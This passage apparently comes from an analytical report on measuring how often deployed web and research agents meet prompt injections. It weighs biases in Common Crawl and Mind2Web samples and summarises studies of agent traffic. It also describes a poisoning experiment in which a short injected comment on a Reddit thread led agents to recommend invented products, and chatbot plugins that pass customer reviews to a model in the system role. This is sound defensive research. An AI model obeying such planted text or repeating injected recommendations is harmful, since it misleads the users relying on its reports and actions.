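| Agents behave like models writing summaries | Agents read more pages and can act, but may have better protection | Unknown |
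| Every visit is an independent draw | Thousands of agents may read the same popular page | Same average, but cases arrive in bursts |

The assumption about visits matters most. The figure of 480 may be far too high if agents mostly use large, well-run shops, or far too low if one hostile review appears on a best-selling product. Crawling more pages would not resolve this uncertainty.

Following an injection also doesn't always cause a loss. Most of the injections are requests for nonsense, and only 13 of the 15,387 are attempts to steal data. If agents met and followed those 13 as often as the rest, the 480 cases a week would include about one attempted theft every two and a half weeks, though the phrase search probably undercounted theft.

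The trial of 5,200 runs was too small to rule out trouble on this scale. Even if the models had resisted every injection, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 3/5,200, or 0.058%, on the rate of successful injections. At 80,000 hostile pages a week, that is up to 46 successful injections a week.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study this gap between small tests and heavy use. They drop the assumption that every input carries the same risk, and write the chance of at least one failure as

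1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

where each input has its own probability. They found that the few inputs with the highest probabilities often account for much of the total risk. An average of 0.6% could mean that every injection works occasionally, or that a few work nearly every time and the rest never do. In the second case, the danger depends almost entirely on how many people's agents meet those few.

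Their method estimates the probability for each test input and extends the trend among the ten highest probabilities to a much larger number of inputs. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the right answer. This is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, and the method might work for injections collected from the web. But it requires the test inputs and the later ones to come from the same source, so it would have the same problem with visits.

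### Estimates, upper bounds and guarantees

An estimate is the best single figure the data and assumptions support, such as 0.10% of untrusted elements or 480 cases a week. The true value may be higher or lower.

A statistical upper bound is a figure that the true rate is unlikely to exceed if the assumptions are correct. For the no-cue share, the bound is 0.13% if the elements are independent and the labels are right, and about 0.32% if ρ is 0.1. "95%" means that the method would produce an interval containing the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples. The bound doesn't account for a biased annotator, an unrepresentative collection or changes to the web since the crawl. There is no such bound for the 480 cases a week, because nobody has a random sample of the pages that agents visit.

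Very low bounds also need a lot of data. To show that ten million users would suffer fewer than one case a week, a company would need a rate below one in ten billion pages. By the rule of three, that takes 30 billion page visits without a failure, or three weeks of use by all ten million people. In practice, the company could collect this evidence only after releasing the product, and only if it could recognise every failure.

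A guarantee comes from how a system works, so it needs no sample. Prismata guarantees that Eve's review can't influence the gate's decision about a button when the review is off that button's path. This holds even on pages nobody has crawled, and it would still hold if half the buttons on the web had strangers' text on their paths. Counting pages only measures how often the condition is met. If it is met 99.9% of the time, that doesn't mean Prismata stops 99.9% of attacks, because Eve can look for a page where it isn't met.

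## How well do Common Crawl and Mind2Web stand for the web?

A margin of error applies only to the population a sample came from. A sampling frame is the list of items a sample could include, and a bigger sample doesn't add anything the frame leaves out. Common Crawl's frame is the set of addresses its crawler knows about and is allowed to fetch. Mind2Web's frame is 137 websites and the tasks paid workers thought up for them. Both differ from the web that agents use, in ways that push the structural rate and the hostile rate in different directions.

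### How Common Crawl chooses its pages

Common Crawl tries to make each monthly archive both representative and diverse, but these aims conflict. A few enormous sites would fill a purely proportional sample, so the crawler limits how many pages it takes from each host.

Suppose a marketplace has 10 million pages and 1,000 small companies have 100 pages each, so the marketplace has 99% of the pages. If the crawler takes only 100,000 pages from the marketplace and everything from the small companies, the marketplace's share of the archive falls to 50%. Large marketplaces and forums hold much of the web's text from strangers, so limits like this probably reduce how much of that text the archive contains.

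The crawler also favours some sites over others. According to Common Crawl's *About* page, it prioritises addresses by harmonic centrality, which measures how close a site is to the rest of the web:

H(*x*) = Σ 1 / *d*(*y*, *x*)

The sum runs over every other site *y*, and *d* is the number of links on the shortest route from *y* to *x*. If 100 sites link directly to a shop and another 1,000 reach it in two steps, those sites add 100 + 1,000/2 = 600 to its score. A new scam site that no other site links to scores zero.

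Common Crawl also doesn't follow links marked "nofollow", a mark that forums and blogs often add to links in users' posts. It may therefore miss pages that spammers advertise mainly in comments. Site maps, the lists of pages that sites publish for search engines, partly make up for this. In August 2019, the crawl took a billion addresses from 20 million site maps and news feeds. It still misses servers that appear in no link, site map or feed, so Khodayari and colleagues searched Censys and Shodan.

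Three researchers at the Common Crawl Foundation have tried to measure how complete the crawl is. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, treat it as repeated draws from an urn of domains. In each round the crawler draws a share *c* of the urn, then a share α of the domains survives and new ones replace the rest. If all domains behaved alike, the share of one crawl's domains that reappear *t* crawls later would be

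*g*(*t*) = *c* × α^*t*

The archives from 2020 to 2025 didn't fit this model. Comparing pairs of crawls suggested a stable population, but the growth in the total number of domains seen suggested much more turnover. The researchers explained both patterns by splitting the urn into a permanent core, with about 40% of the domains, and a shell whose members come and go. They estimated the crawler's coverage at about 78% per crawl. By those figures, roughly half of the domains in any one archive belong to the core.

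The 78% figure applies only to domains that are eligible under the crawler's own rules, so it does not measure the share of the whole web that the crawler reaches.

Turnover also makes trends hard to interpret. Common Crawl had never before visited 660.5 million (30%) of the 2.19 billion pages in its April 2026 archive. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but the two sets of pages were partly different. Counting only the pages that appear in both archives would show how much of the rise came from changes on the web rather than changes in the sample.

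### Which sites keep the crawler out?

Site owners can refuse particular crawlers in a file called robots.txt, and Common Crawl obeys it. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) collected these files from the million most-visited sites in Google Chrome's usage data. In August and September 2025, 9.5% of the sites barred Common Crawl's crawler completely.

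GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, was barred by 10.6% of the sites overall, 13.4% of the top 100,000 and 25.2% of the top thousand. The share also varied by subject, from 4.0% of shopping sites to more than 14% of entertainment and news sites. If owners treat Common Crawl's crawler in much the same way, the archive includes most shops, probably Alice's bow tie shop among them, but has larger gaps among popular sites and among news and entertainment sites.

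Many site owners distinguish between crawlers that collect training data and tools that fetch a page for a user. Only 6.5% of the sites barred ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses for such requests. At least 3% of the top million, or 30,000 sites, must therefore bar Common Crawl but allow ChatGPT-User.

Pages behind logins are a bigger omission. Google points out that Common Crawl lacks most social media, including Facebook, LinkedIn and X, because of login walls and rules against crawling. The archive includes blogs, forums and their comments, but much of what people write for each other is on the missing platforms. Private messages, order histories and account pages are missing too, and Khodayari and colleagues note that agents often do personal tasks there. Google has left social media for a separate study, so its published results don't cover the sites where posting to strangers is easiest.

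Mistakes can also leave gaps. In September 2022, Common Crawl added a faulty entry to its list of excluded addresses, which kept a number of country-level domains out of certain crawls until October 2023. The error doesn't affect the counts from 2025 and 2026.

### Is it the "English-speaking web"?

Common Crawl contains a substantial share of non-English text, although Google describes it as a repository of sites "from the English-speaking web". *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) sampled 71 of the crawls and put the English share of the text at 61% to 63%, counting bilingual pages as English. In a crawl from March 2025, Common Crawl found 42% of addresses under country domains such as .de or .jp, although that group also includes the domains of English-speaking countries such as Britain and Australia.

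English seems to be over-represented in Common Crawl. It was the language of 49.6% of websites in February 2026, according to W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found it on 50.5% of the top million sites. These are shares of sites, while the archive figure is a share of pages, so the difference only roughly indicates the size of the imbalance. Common Crawl acknowledges the imbalance and invites speakers of other languages to submit addresses.

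Google's phrase would fairly describe both its own search and the one by Khodayari and colleagues, because both teams looked for English wording. The search therefore had little chance of finding anything on the non-English pages, which make up about two fifths of the denominator. If all 9,676 hostile pages were in English, the rate among English pages would be about 13 per million, compared with 8 per million overall. If hostile text is as common in other languages as in English, 13 per million would be the better figure for the whole archive.

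### The page before its scripts run

Common Crawl stores each server's response. Siteline's *Common Crawl*, a vendor's guide, says the crawler does not run JavaScript, the code that builds or changes a page once it reaches the browser. On many shopping sites, the server sends a basic page with the product's name and price, and scripts then fetch the reviews, advertisements and recommended sellers. The archived copy of such a page is therefore missing Eve's review.

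This omission affects text from strangers more than text from the developer, since reviews and advertisements are the parts that sites most often load late. It lowers the structural count, and also the hostile count, because a phrase search can't find a review that isn't in the file. Prismata works on the page after its scripts have run, so the archived half of its evidence describes a different version of the page from the one the defence receives. The crawler also cuts off very long files, but the average page in the April 2026 archive is only about 190 kilobytes, so this probably matters little.

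Villa and Tan identified clickable elements by their markup, but many sites use scripts to make elements clickable, which the markup doesn't show. At runtime, Prismata gets its list of interactive elements from the browser's developer tools, which can detect these cases. The count may therefore have missed some clickable elements that Prismata would have to judge, in which case 1.2% is too low.

Archived pages also go out of date. About a third of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone three months after the crawl. Khodayari and colleagues checked by hand whether these injections only seemed to be missing because the sites showed different content to automated browsers.

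They also checked the Internet Archive's older copies of the affected pages. The injected text was already in 93.1% of the copies from three months before the crawl, 77.3% from six months before and 65.8% from a year before. They conclude that injections last a long time.

That conclusion applies to the injections a crawl is likely to catch. The crawler usually fetches a page at one moment, so it is certain to find text that stays up for the whole month but has about a 7% chance of finding text that a moderator deletes after two days. The crawl therefore misses most short-lived attempts, which may well include the reviews that shops delete for being malicious, and the typical injection looks more durable than it is. The share of pages that are hostile at any given time is not distorted.

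### Why did 10,000 domains yield only 2,832?

Villa and Tan don't explain the loss of the other 7,168 domains. Their March 2026 crawl probably reached far more than the 2,832 that remain. Figures from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti allow a rough check. In September 2025, 55.6% of the top million sites, or about 556,000, had a robots.txt file. Common Crawl's archives contained an average of 409,000 valid robots.txt files from the same sites, or 74% as many. The average covers earlier years, when some of the sites may not have existed, so the crawler's present reach could be higher.

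Blocking explains part of the loss. If a quarter of the 10,000 domains barred the crawler, as a quarter of the top thousand bar GPTBot, blocking would account for 2,500 of the missing domains and leave 4,668 unexplained. Some of those are probably not websites in the usual sense. Several of the rankings that Tranco averages count domain name lookups, so the list includes domains that only deliver advertisements, images or software updates.

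The remaining domains may have had fewer than 100 archived pages, since every domain that stayed in the sample supplied exactly 100. Losing image servers doesn't harm a study of web agents, but losing webmail, banking and other services that keep all but a few pages behind a login is more serious, because a wrong click there can do serious harm.

The team then sampled one page from each domain for labelling, and the paper doesn't say whether this was the home page or one of the other 99. A shop's home page may have no reviews, while almost every product page has some. If the team mostly used home pages, the sample would contain much less text from strangers than a customer would see on the same sites.

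### What Mind2Web adds

Mind2Web avoids several of these problems because its pages come from a working browser after their scripts had run, but it covers only popular American sites for travel, shopping, entertainment, services and information. Paid workers invented its tasks, and a worker given an airline's site is probably more likely to book a flight than to read the complaints under a company announcement.

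The dataset also dates from 2023. Sites have redesigned their pages since then, and Online-Mind2Web, a 2025 successor that tests agents on live sites, had to drop or rewrite some tasks that no longer worked. The old pages are still usable for studying structure if layouts haven't changed much. They are almost useless for estimating the hostile rate, because hardly anybody was writing instructions to web agents when the workers recorded them.

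Villa and Tan took 2,832 pages from the 137 sites, or about 21 per site. They spread the pages evenly across tasks, which keeps long tasks from dominating, but a few sites can still dominate because some have far more text from strangers than others.

### Nine untrusted elements a page, or 23?

The two halves of the Prismata corpus have the same number of pages, but very different amounts of untrusted content.

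| | Common Crawl | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 2,832 | 2,832 |
| Sites | 2,832 | at most 137 |
| Untrusted elements | 24,992 | 65,416 |
| Untrusted elements per page | 8.8 | 23.1 |

An average Mind2Web page has 2.6 times as many. Missing scripts must account for some of the difference, especially on shopping sites, but the choice of sites also matters. Tranco's top domains include universities, software companies and government departments, where outsiders write little of the text, while Mind2Web has travel agencies and marketplaces, where other companies supply the listings.

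The choice of page may matter as much as the scripts do. A random page from a large site may be a help article or an old press release, whereas someone doing a task goes to search results and product pages, which are full of listings and reviews. A few unusual sites could also have a large effect. If five of the 137 sites had 300 untrusted elements on each page (an invented figure), they would supply about 31,000 of the 65,416.

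Villa and Tan do not report two counts that would separate these explanations. Opening the 2,832 archived addresses in a browser and counting again would show the effect of scripts. Counting archived pages from Mind2Web's own 137 sites would show the effect of site choice. Most of any remaining difference would come from the tasks.

The mix of sources affects the published percentages, which pool the two halves and draw 72% of their elements from Mind2Web. The paper doesn't report how many of the 94 cases without a structural cue came from each half. Depending on the split, the pooled 0.10% could reflect a share anywhere from zero to 0.38% in Common Crawl and from zero to 0.14% in Mind2Web. The pooled figure also depends on the decision to take equal numbers of pages, which was convenient but doesn't reflect how agents divide their time.

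### Popular sites and the rest

Khodayari and colleagues found that injection rates were lower in the top 10,000 of Tranco's ranking and rose sharply beyond rank 100,000, though they show this rise only in charts. They also describe a concentration of injections between ranks 100,000 and 1 million, but 90% of the list lies in that range, so the rise in the rate is more informative.

Sites for job listings, web hosting, shopping and phone services were exceptions, with raised rates even in some of the higher ranks, while banks and airlines had fairly low rates. Job sites and shops let outsiders post and give them a reason to. The exceptions are also among the sites where people are most likely to send an agent.

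A sample of popular sites is a reasonable choice for Villa and Tan, who wanted to know how pages on heavily used sites are built, but it would underestimate how common hostile text is on the web as a whole. Someone using it for that purpose could wrongly conclude that attackers had hardly started. The no-cue share may not change with popularity in the same way, because small sites often use standard templates with plain class names, while some large ones, such as Booking, generate names that mean nothing to a reader.

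Top lists also differ from the wider web in language. OBDILCI's *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* puts the share of sites with more than one language at 33.7% in Tranco's top million and 15% on the whole web, though some of its figures are estimates. The mix of sites in a top list also depends on its cut-off, with adult sites making up 20.3% of Chrome's top thousand but only 3.7% of its top million.

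Popularity lists follow people's browsing much more closely than a crawl does. The million sites that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied received 95% of Chrome's page loads in August 2025. Common Crawl's April 2026 archive has pages from 35.4 million registered domains, so more than 34 million of them share the remaining 5% or so of page loads. Counting archived pages gives a page on one of those domains the same weight as a best-selling product's page.

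The study of AI-generated text shows how much this can matter. It weights pages by PageRank, roughly the share of time a reader following links at random would spend on each page.

| Group of pages, by PageRank | Share of archived pages | Share of a random reader's time |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4.2% | 30.2% |
| Tail | 38.0% | 21.3% |

A page in the top group gets about 13 times as much of the reader's time as one in the tail, so exposure depends on where the hostile pages are. If the archive's eight hostile pages per million were all in the tail, the random reader would meet hostile text on about 4.5 of every million pages read, compared with about 58 if they were all in the top group.

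The results by Tranco rank suggest that the lower figure is more accurate for now, because hostile text is less common on the most popular sites. But PageRank is based on links rather than visits, and an agent with a task doesn't follow links at random.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took a billion tokens of text from a September 2025 Common Crawl archive and compared its subjects and languages with those of Chrome's top million sites. The two looked similar, except that the archive had too few adult pages and too many German ones. This is reassuring about subject matter but less so about text from strangers, because a shopping page counts as shopping whether or not the file includes its reviews.

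The table lists the likely effect of each bias. "Too low" means the published figure is probably below the true figure for the pages people use, unless the row names another comparison.

| Bias | Likely direction | Rate it affects |
|---|---|---|
| No pages behind logins, little social media | Too low for the amount of strangers' text; probably too low for hostile text | Structural and hostile |
| Limits on pages per host | Too low, because large forums and marketplaces lose most | Structural and hostile |
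| Sites that bar the crawler | Unclear; news and famous sites lose more than shops | Structural and hostile |
| Scripts not run | Too low, because late-loading reviews and advertisements are missing | Structural and hostile |
| Click behaviour added by scripts | Too low for the share of strangers' text above something clickable | Structural |
| English search phrases | Too low, by up to about 40% if other languages have as much hostile text | Hostile |
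| Unlinked and very new pages missing | Probably too low | Hostile |
| Only domains with 100 archived pages | Unclear; services that are mostly behind a login drop out | Structural |
| Sample limited to the top 10,000 sites | Too low for the web as a whole; unclear for the no-cue share | Hostile and structural |
| Mind2Web's sites and tasks | Too high for the amount of strangers' text on ordinary pages; perhaps about right for shopping and travel tasks | Structural |
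| Mind2Web's age | Unclear for layouts; too old to show attacks on agents | Structural and hostile |
| Every archived page counts once | Too high if hostile pages get few visits, too low if they get many | Encounter, when estimated from the hostile rate |

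## What do deployed agents read, as opposed to what crawlers archive?

An agent reads a page because its user already has it open, a search returned it, or another page linked to it. The same few pages can come up for thousands of users. When Alice's agent looks for the best-reviewed bow tie, it will probably open a handful of search results and none of the other two billion pages in Common Crawl's archive, so whether it encounters hostile text depends on what those few results contain.

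Few companies publish records of what agents do. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for agents, reports that evidence about the environments agents access is limited. Most public evidence comes from companies that make agents or sell software to detect them.

### Where do people send their agents?

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account. All but one of the team work at Perplexity, which makes Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. They classified the requests that 100,000 randomly chosen users made to the Comet agent between July and October 2025. Productivity tasks made up 36% of requests, learning and research 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%.

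| Where the agent worked | Share of requests | Would a public crawl hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Docs, Sheets, Slides and Forms | 12.0% | Mostly not |
| Email | 11.2% | No |
| LinkedIn | 9.4% | Mostly not |
| YouTube | 7.0% | Public pages at most |
| Instagram, X and Facebook | 6.3% | Mostly not |
| Amazon | 3.5% | Public pages at most |
| Messaging services | 2.5% | No |

The rows marked "no" or "mostly not" add up to about 41% of requests. Comet's users therefore sent their agents most often to the kinds of pages that Common Crawl misses because they require a login. Mind2Web doesn't fill this gap, since its tasks are mainly shopping, travel and entertainment.

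Email matters most here because anyone who knows Alice's address can put text in her inbox. Strangers can also message her on LinkedIn or share a document with her. Email, documents and messages made up roughly a quarter of what Comet's agent did, but none of the published counts covers them, so the counts provide no estimate of the structural rate or the hostile rate for that quarter.

These users were early adopters, and Perplexity had given university students early access, which probably explains why help with coursework was so common. The shares are also of requests rather than pages, so a request to compare 40 kettles counts the same as a request to unsubscribe from one newsletter.

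### The view from the websites

HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, counts agent traffic arriving at its customers' sites. In its *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), shops received 46% of that traffic in August, media sites 36%, travel sites 16%, and online software services only 0.67%. Product and search pages accounted for 80% of the activity, account pages for 7.1%, and checkout and payment for 2.1%.

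Both sets of figures could be right. HUMAN Security sees only the sites that pay for its product, and if Google's and LinkedIn's aren't among them, it would miss most of what Comet's users did. It also counts traffic, so an agent that opens 40 kettle listings adds far more to the total than one that edits a document. Traffic is closer to the right unit for an encounter rate, but Perplexity's data cover a wider range of sites. Nobody has published counts of the pages agents read across everything they do.

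The mix of agents also changes quickly. Comet sent 40.7% of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security observed in August 2026. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the same firm's figures that Comet's share was 3.6% by October, when Meta's agent, Muse, sent 59%. Comet's share may have fallen because other agents' traffic grew, even if its own users were as active as before. But a 2025 study of Comet now describes a small part of the agent traffic at the sites the firm observed. Product and search pages still dominated in October, with 85% of agent traffic.

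Agents remain a small part of web traffic. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, found that 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days were agents browsing for a person, or about one in 300 excluding bots. His company sells agent detection, so it has little reason to understate the number. But traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms rose 7,851% in a year, or roughly 80-fold, according to a HUMAN Security estimate cited by Fortune (2026).

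Most AI-driven traffic comes from crawlers. PPC Land reports that HUMAN Security's breakdown for December 2025 was 74% training crawlers, 24% scrapers and 1.7% agents. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* puts AI training at 52% of crawler requests in June 2026. The "AI traffic" in a site's server logs therefore comes mostly from programs that collect text, and the site owner can learn little from it about what Alice's agent encounters. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found are also aimed at programs that collect text.

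### Hostile pages that an agent did read

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), several of them from Perplexity, looked for hostile text in pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's own detector had flagged about 603,000 of these pages. The team added a daily sample of pages containing suspicious phrases and, after removing duplicates, had 1.09 million pages.

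Three language models then judged each page twice, and the team kept the 58,036 pages for which at least four of the six verdicts were "injection". These were 5.3% of the pages that already looked suspicious, so the figure isn't an encounter rate. Even if the detector had flagged all 58,036, about nine in ten of its alarms would have been false according to the models' verdicts.

The count is six times the 9,676 pages that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed in half a monthly crawl. But Chen and colleagues don't report how many pages the agent read. The agent would have had to read about 7.2 billion different pages, or 19 million a day, for its encounter rate to equal the archive's 8.1 per million. If it read a tenth as many, its rate was ten times the archive's.

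Either is possible, and Perplexity could settle the matter by publishing one number. Comet's users made hundreds of millions of queries in its first three and a half months, but most of those didn't involve the agent, and many would have led to the same pages.

In 24.4% of the benchmark's pages, the injection and the page have no language in common, usually because the injection is in English and the page is not. English-only searches of Common Crawl may therefore catch more injections on non-English pages than the pages' language would suggest, so the earlier correction to 13 per million looks too high.

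Chen and colleagues also tested the injections on seven agents without altering them. The injections succeeded in 0.5% to 4.0% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the agent. Khodayari and colleagues found similar rates, 0.2% to 3.9%, in their summarising trial, even though Chen's agents had tools and the summarising models had none.

### Eleven topics, five research agents

Perplexity's data don't show which pages come up repeatedly. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) could identify such pages for agents they ran themselves at Cornell Tech. A deep-research agent turns one question into many web searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations. It doesn't buy things or fill in forms, so the likely harm is a misleading report.

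The team wrote 230 starting questions on 199 topics and had a language model rephrase them. From the results, they drew 11 groups of related questions, 176 questions in all. The groups included questions about cancelling a Comcast subscription, choosing antivirus software and finding Mexican food in Austin. The team ran every question through three open-source systems (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) and two commercial ones, from OpenAI and Google.

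For the open systems they could log each page that a search returned. The commercial systems reveal only the pages they cite.

| System | Pages retrieved | User-generated share of retrieved pages | User-generated share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 2,200 | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| STORM | 5,007 | 18.7% | 18.6% |
| OmniThink | 1,043 | 23.4% | 18.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | Not visible | Not visible | 12.1% |
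| OpenAI Deep Research | Not visible | Not visible | 0.4% |

OpenAI's system cited three user-generated pages out of 748. It may have read many more without citing them, or its search may have excluded them. The citations alone can't distinguish these cases, and text can influence a report even if the report doesn't cite it.

"User-generated" here means a page on one of eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia. Reddit supplied more than half of these pages in each open system. Eve's review on a shop's own site wouldn't count, so the table understates how much strangers' text the agents received. But Zhang and colleagues picked topics where people were likely to find community advice and where manipulation could do harm, so the shares would probably be lower for an average question.

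### How often does the same page come back?

A share of 20% can mean two very different things for an attacker. Zhang and colleagues capture the difference with a measure they call recurrence. For a page *u* and a group of related questions,

recurrence(*u*) = questions for which the agent retrieves *u* / questions in the group

Suppose five people ask an agent about bow ties in slightly different words. The agent retrieves ten pages for each person, two of which are Reddit threads.

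| | The same two threads every time | Two new threads every time |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's share of retrieved pages | 20% | 20% |
| Different threads retrieved | 2 | 10 |
| Recurrence of each thread | 5/5 = 1 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Questions that one altered thread reaches | 5 | 1 |

The real agents' results fell between those in these columns. STORM retrieved each of 163 user-generated pages for at least two questions in the same group. Co-STORM did the same for 54 pages and OmniThink for 40. OmniThink returned one YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing a particular pair of products, which is a recurrence of 1.

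The number of recurring pages varied a lot by topic. STORM found 48 about cancelling Comcast but only one about weight-loss supplements, where health authorities and other official sources probably fill the results. STORM and Co-STORM had 37 recurring pages in common, so a comment on one of those pages could reach users of both systems.

### What one altered page did

To find out what such a comment would do, Zhang and colleagues simulated one without altering the live web. Their software intercepted search results before they reached the agent. If the chosen page was among them, the software added about 13 words recommending an invented product, restaurant or service. Otherwise, the agent received the usual results.

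They recorded three events separately. Exposure means that the agent received the altered page, citation that the report listed it as a source, and mention that the report named the invented product. No report named the product without exposure, so

P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention | exposure)

| One altered page per topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
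| Citation | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Mention | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Mention, among exposed runs | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

For Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 gives the 30.7% in the third row. The paper's abstract describes 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cite the added text, but in the results those figures are in the last row, which counts only runs that received the page. Across all reports, between a fifth and just over a third recommended something that doesn't exist.

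Zhang and colleagues call exposure, meaning whether the system receives an altered page, the bottleneck. This is true of Co-STORM's citations, because the system cited the altered page every time the search returned it. The page sometimes didn't come up because an agent words its searches differently on each run and the search engine ranks the results differently. Altering three pages instead of one raised exposure to between 66% and 88%.

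The label fits mentions less well, since all three systems lost a larger share of runs after exposure than before it. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. It used 460 questions about medical supplements, adapted from real posts and more varied than the original groups. Co-STORM's exposure dropped from 60.6% to 21.5%, but once exposed, it recommended the invented compound 46.5% of the time, close to the earlier 50.6%. The overall mention rate therefore fell from 30.7% to 10% mostly because exposure fell.

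Some conditions favoured the attacker. The team chose each page from the agent's own search records, which an outsider would have to approximate with an ordinary search engine. They didn't test whether moderators would delete the comment. The open systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model may be harder to mislead. Even with GPT-4o-mini, STORM never recommended the invented cryptocurrency in the runs where it received the page.

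However, the team always put the text last, where an agent is most likely to cut it off. They also repeated the test with whole Reddit threads, altering three pages per topic. In that test, the added text made up at most 4% of what the agent retrieved, but 30% to 53% of exposed runs still mentioned the product.

Thirteen words of praise for a restaurant contain no instruction to an AI system. The phrase list that Khodayari and colleagues used wouldn't match them, and Villa and Tan's definition of cross-site prompting excludes persuasion alone. But how often agents read added text depends on the page and the search, not on what the text asks for. A hostile instruction on the same thread would reach agents about as often as the praise, although the share of agents that followed it could be very different.

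### Could the agent leave strangers' text out?

The simplest defence is to block all eight platforms, which stops this attack completely. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM, the system retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and didn't search for replacements.

They conclude that blocking makes the reports worse, but the average quality score, assigned by another language model, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. They argue that such scores mostly reflect how well the report is written and hardly reflect the loss of first-hand experience. That may be true, but then the experiment doesn't show how much quality suffers. Blocking also does nothing about reviews on shopping sites or comments on smaller forums.

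Detectors that look for unnatural text did little better than chance, scoring between 0.62 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The added text was more fluent than ordinary Reddit posts, so a filter that removed odd-sounding text would have kept the advertisement and thrown out real people's comments.

Checking the finished report didn't work either. Only a sentence or two had changed, so an altered report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on related questions were to each other.

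The team also estimated how many model calls it would add to have a language model screen each page. Screening only the user-generated pages would increase the number of calls by 7% to 11%, and screening every page would increase it by 33% to 61%. They didn't measure how many altered pages the screening would catch.

### One page, two rates

These results allow a comparison between an archive rate and a visit-weighted rate, which counts each page as often as agents read it. Suppose agents like Co-STORM answer 100,000 questions a week, 1,000 of them about one topic, and a stranger alters the thread that the agents retrieve most often for that topic. At Co-STORM's average exposure, 606 of the 1,000 runs retrieve the altered thread. Each run retrieves an average of 12.5 pages, so all 100,000 runs together make 1.25 million page reads.

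archive rate = 1 / 1.2 billion ≈ 0.0008 per million pages

visit-weighted rate = 606 / 1.25 million ≈ 485 per million page reads

The second rate is about 580,000 times the first, for the same comment on the same page. (The number of questions and the topic's share of them are invented. The archive is the size of the one that Khodayari and colleagues searched.)

The two rates are linked by a simple ratio:

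visit-weighted rate = archive rate × (average reads of a hostile page / average reads of any page)

The ratio can also be below one. If agents read the 9,676 known hostile pages a thousandth as often as the average page, those pages would make up eight per billion of the pages agents read, compared with eight per million in the archive. Such a low rate is quite plausible for text on obscure sites that was written to annoy scrapers.

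The 485 figure applies to page reads across all topics. Someone who asks about the affected topic has a 61% chance of getting the altered page, and everyone else has almost no chance, so a single encounter rate for all users doesn't show how much a user's risk depends on the topic they ask about.

### Text that arrives without a visit

Even a complete log of an agent's visits would miss text that reaches a model through a stored copy. This happens with the customer-service chatbots that many small businesses add to their websites. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 third-party plugins that provide these chatbots.

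An archive suited the first part of this study because each chatbot plugin leaves recognisable code in the page. Kaya and colleagues found the plugins on 10,417 sites in Common Crawl's August 2024 archive, or about 0.027% of its domains, and on 17,474 sites in April 2025. When they visited 200 of the sites, 125 had a working chatbot.

Fifteen of the 17 plugins can copy text from the owner's site into the chatbot's knowledge base, and none of the 15 separates product descriptions from customer reviews. Seven of them pass this text to the model in the "system" role, which is meant for the developer's instructions and which models learn to treat as the highest authority. In those seven, Eve's review of the bow tie would have the same authority as the shop's rules.

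The archive couldn't show how many chatbots had taken in reviews, so the team questioned the chatbots on 100 random shop sites, each with a working chatbot from the most widely used plugin. Reviews were visible on 36 of the sites, and on 13 of those 36 sites the chatbot gave details that could only have come from a review.

The figure of about 13% applies only to shops with a working chatbot from that plugin, though the abstract describes it as a share of e-commerce websites. With a sample of 100, the true share could be from 7% to 21%. The 13% figure is probably an underestimate, since the team asked each chatbot at most five questions and several refused to discuss customers at all.

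Once a plugin has copied Eve's review, the chatbot can use it in conversations with any later customer who asks about the tie, even one who never opens the page where she posted it. The review counts as one page in an archive, but it wouldn't appear in a record of the pages that such customers or their agents visited.

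## What happens to the measured rates when attackers respond?

Common Crawl's archives hold what people had posted by the day of the crawl. Anyone who learns how a defence works, or notices that more shoppers are using agents, can post something different the next day. Some of the measured rates would then change at once, while others would barely change for months.

| What could change | Who controls it | How quickly | Rate affected |
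|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of hostile text | The attacker | Minutes | Attack success rate, and the hostile rate if a phrase search no longer finds the text |
| Number of hostile posts | The attacker, within limits set by moderators and the supply of accounts | Hours | Hostile rate |
| Sites and pages chosen | The attacker | Hours | Encounter rate, and the success rate against defences that depend on layout |
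| Pages that agents open | Users, search engines and agents' makers, though attackers can push a page up the search results | Days to months | Encounter rate |
| Layout of an honest site | The site's developer | Months or years | Structural rate |

Eve, an attacker who posts a review on a shop's site, can reword her review but can't change the page's layout, such as the position of the "Reply" button. This is the best argument for a defence like Prismata, which relies on layout, over one that tries to recognise hostile wording. The argument applies only to honest sites, because an attacker who owns the site also controls its layout, and even on honest sites Eve can choose where to post.

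### Searching for the weak pages

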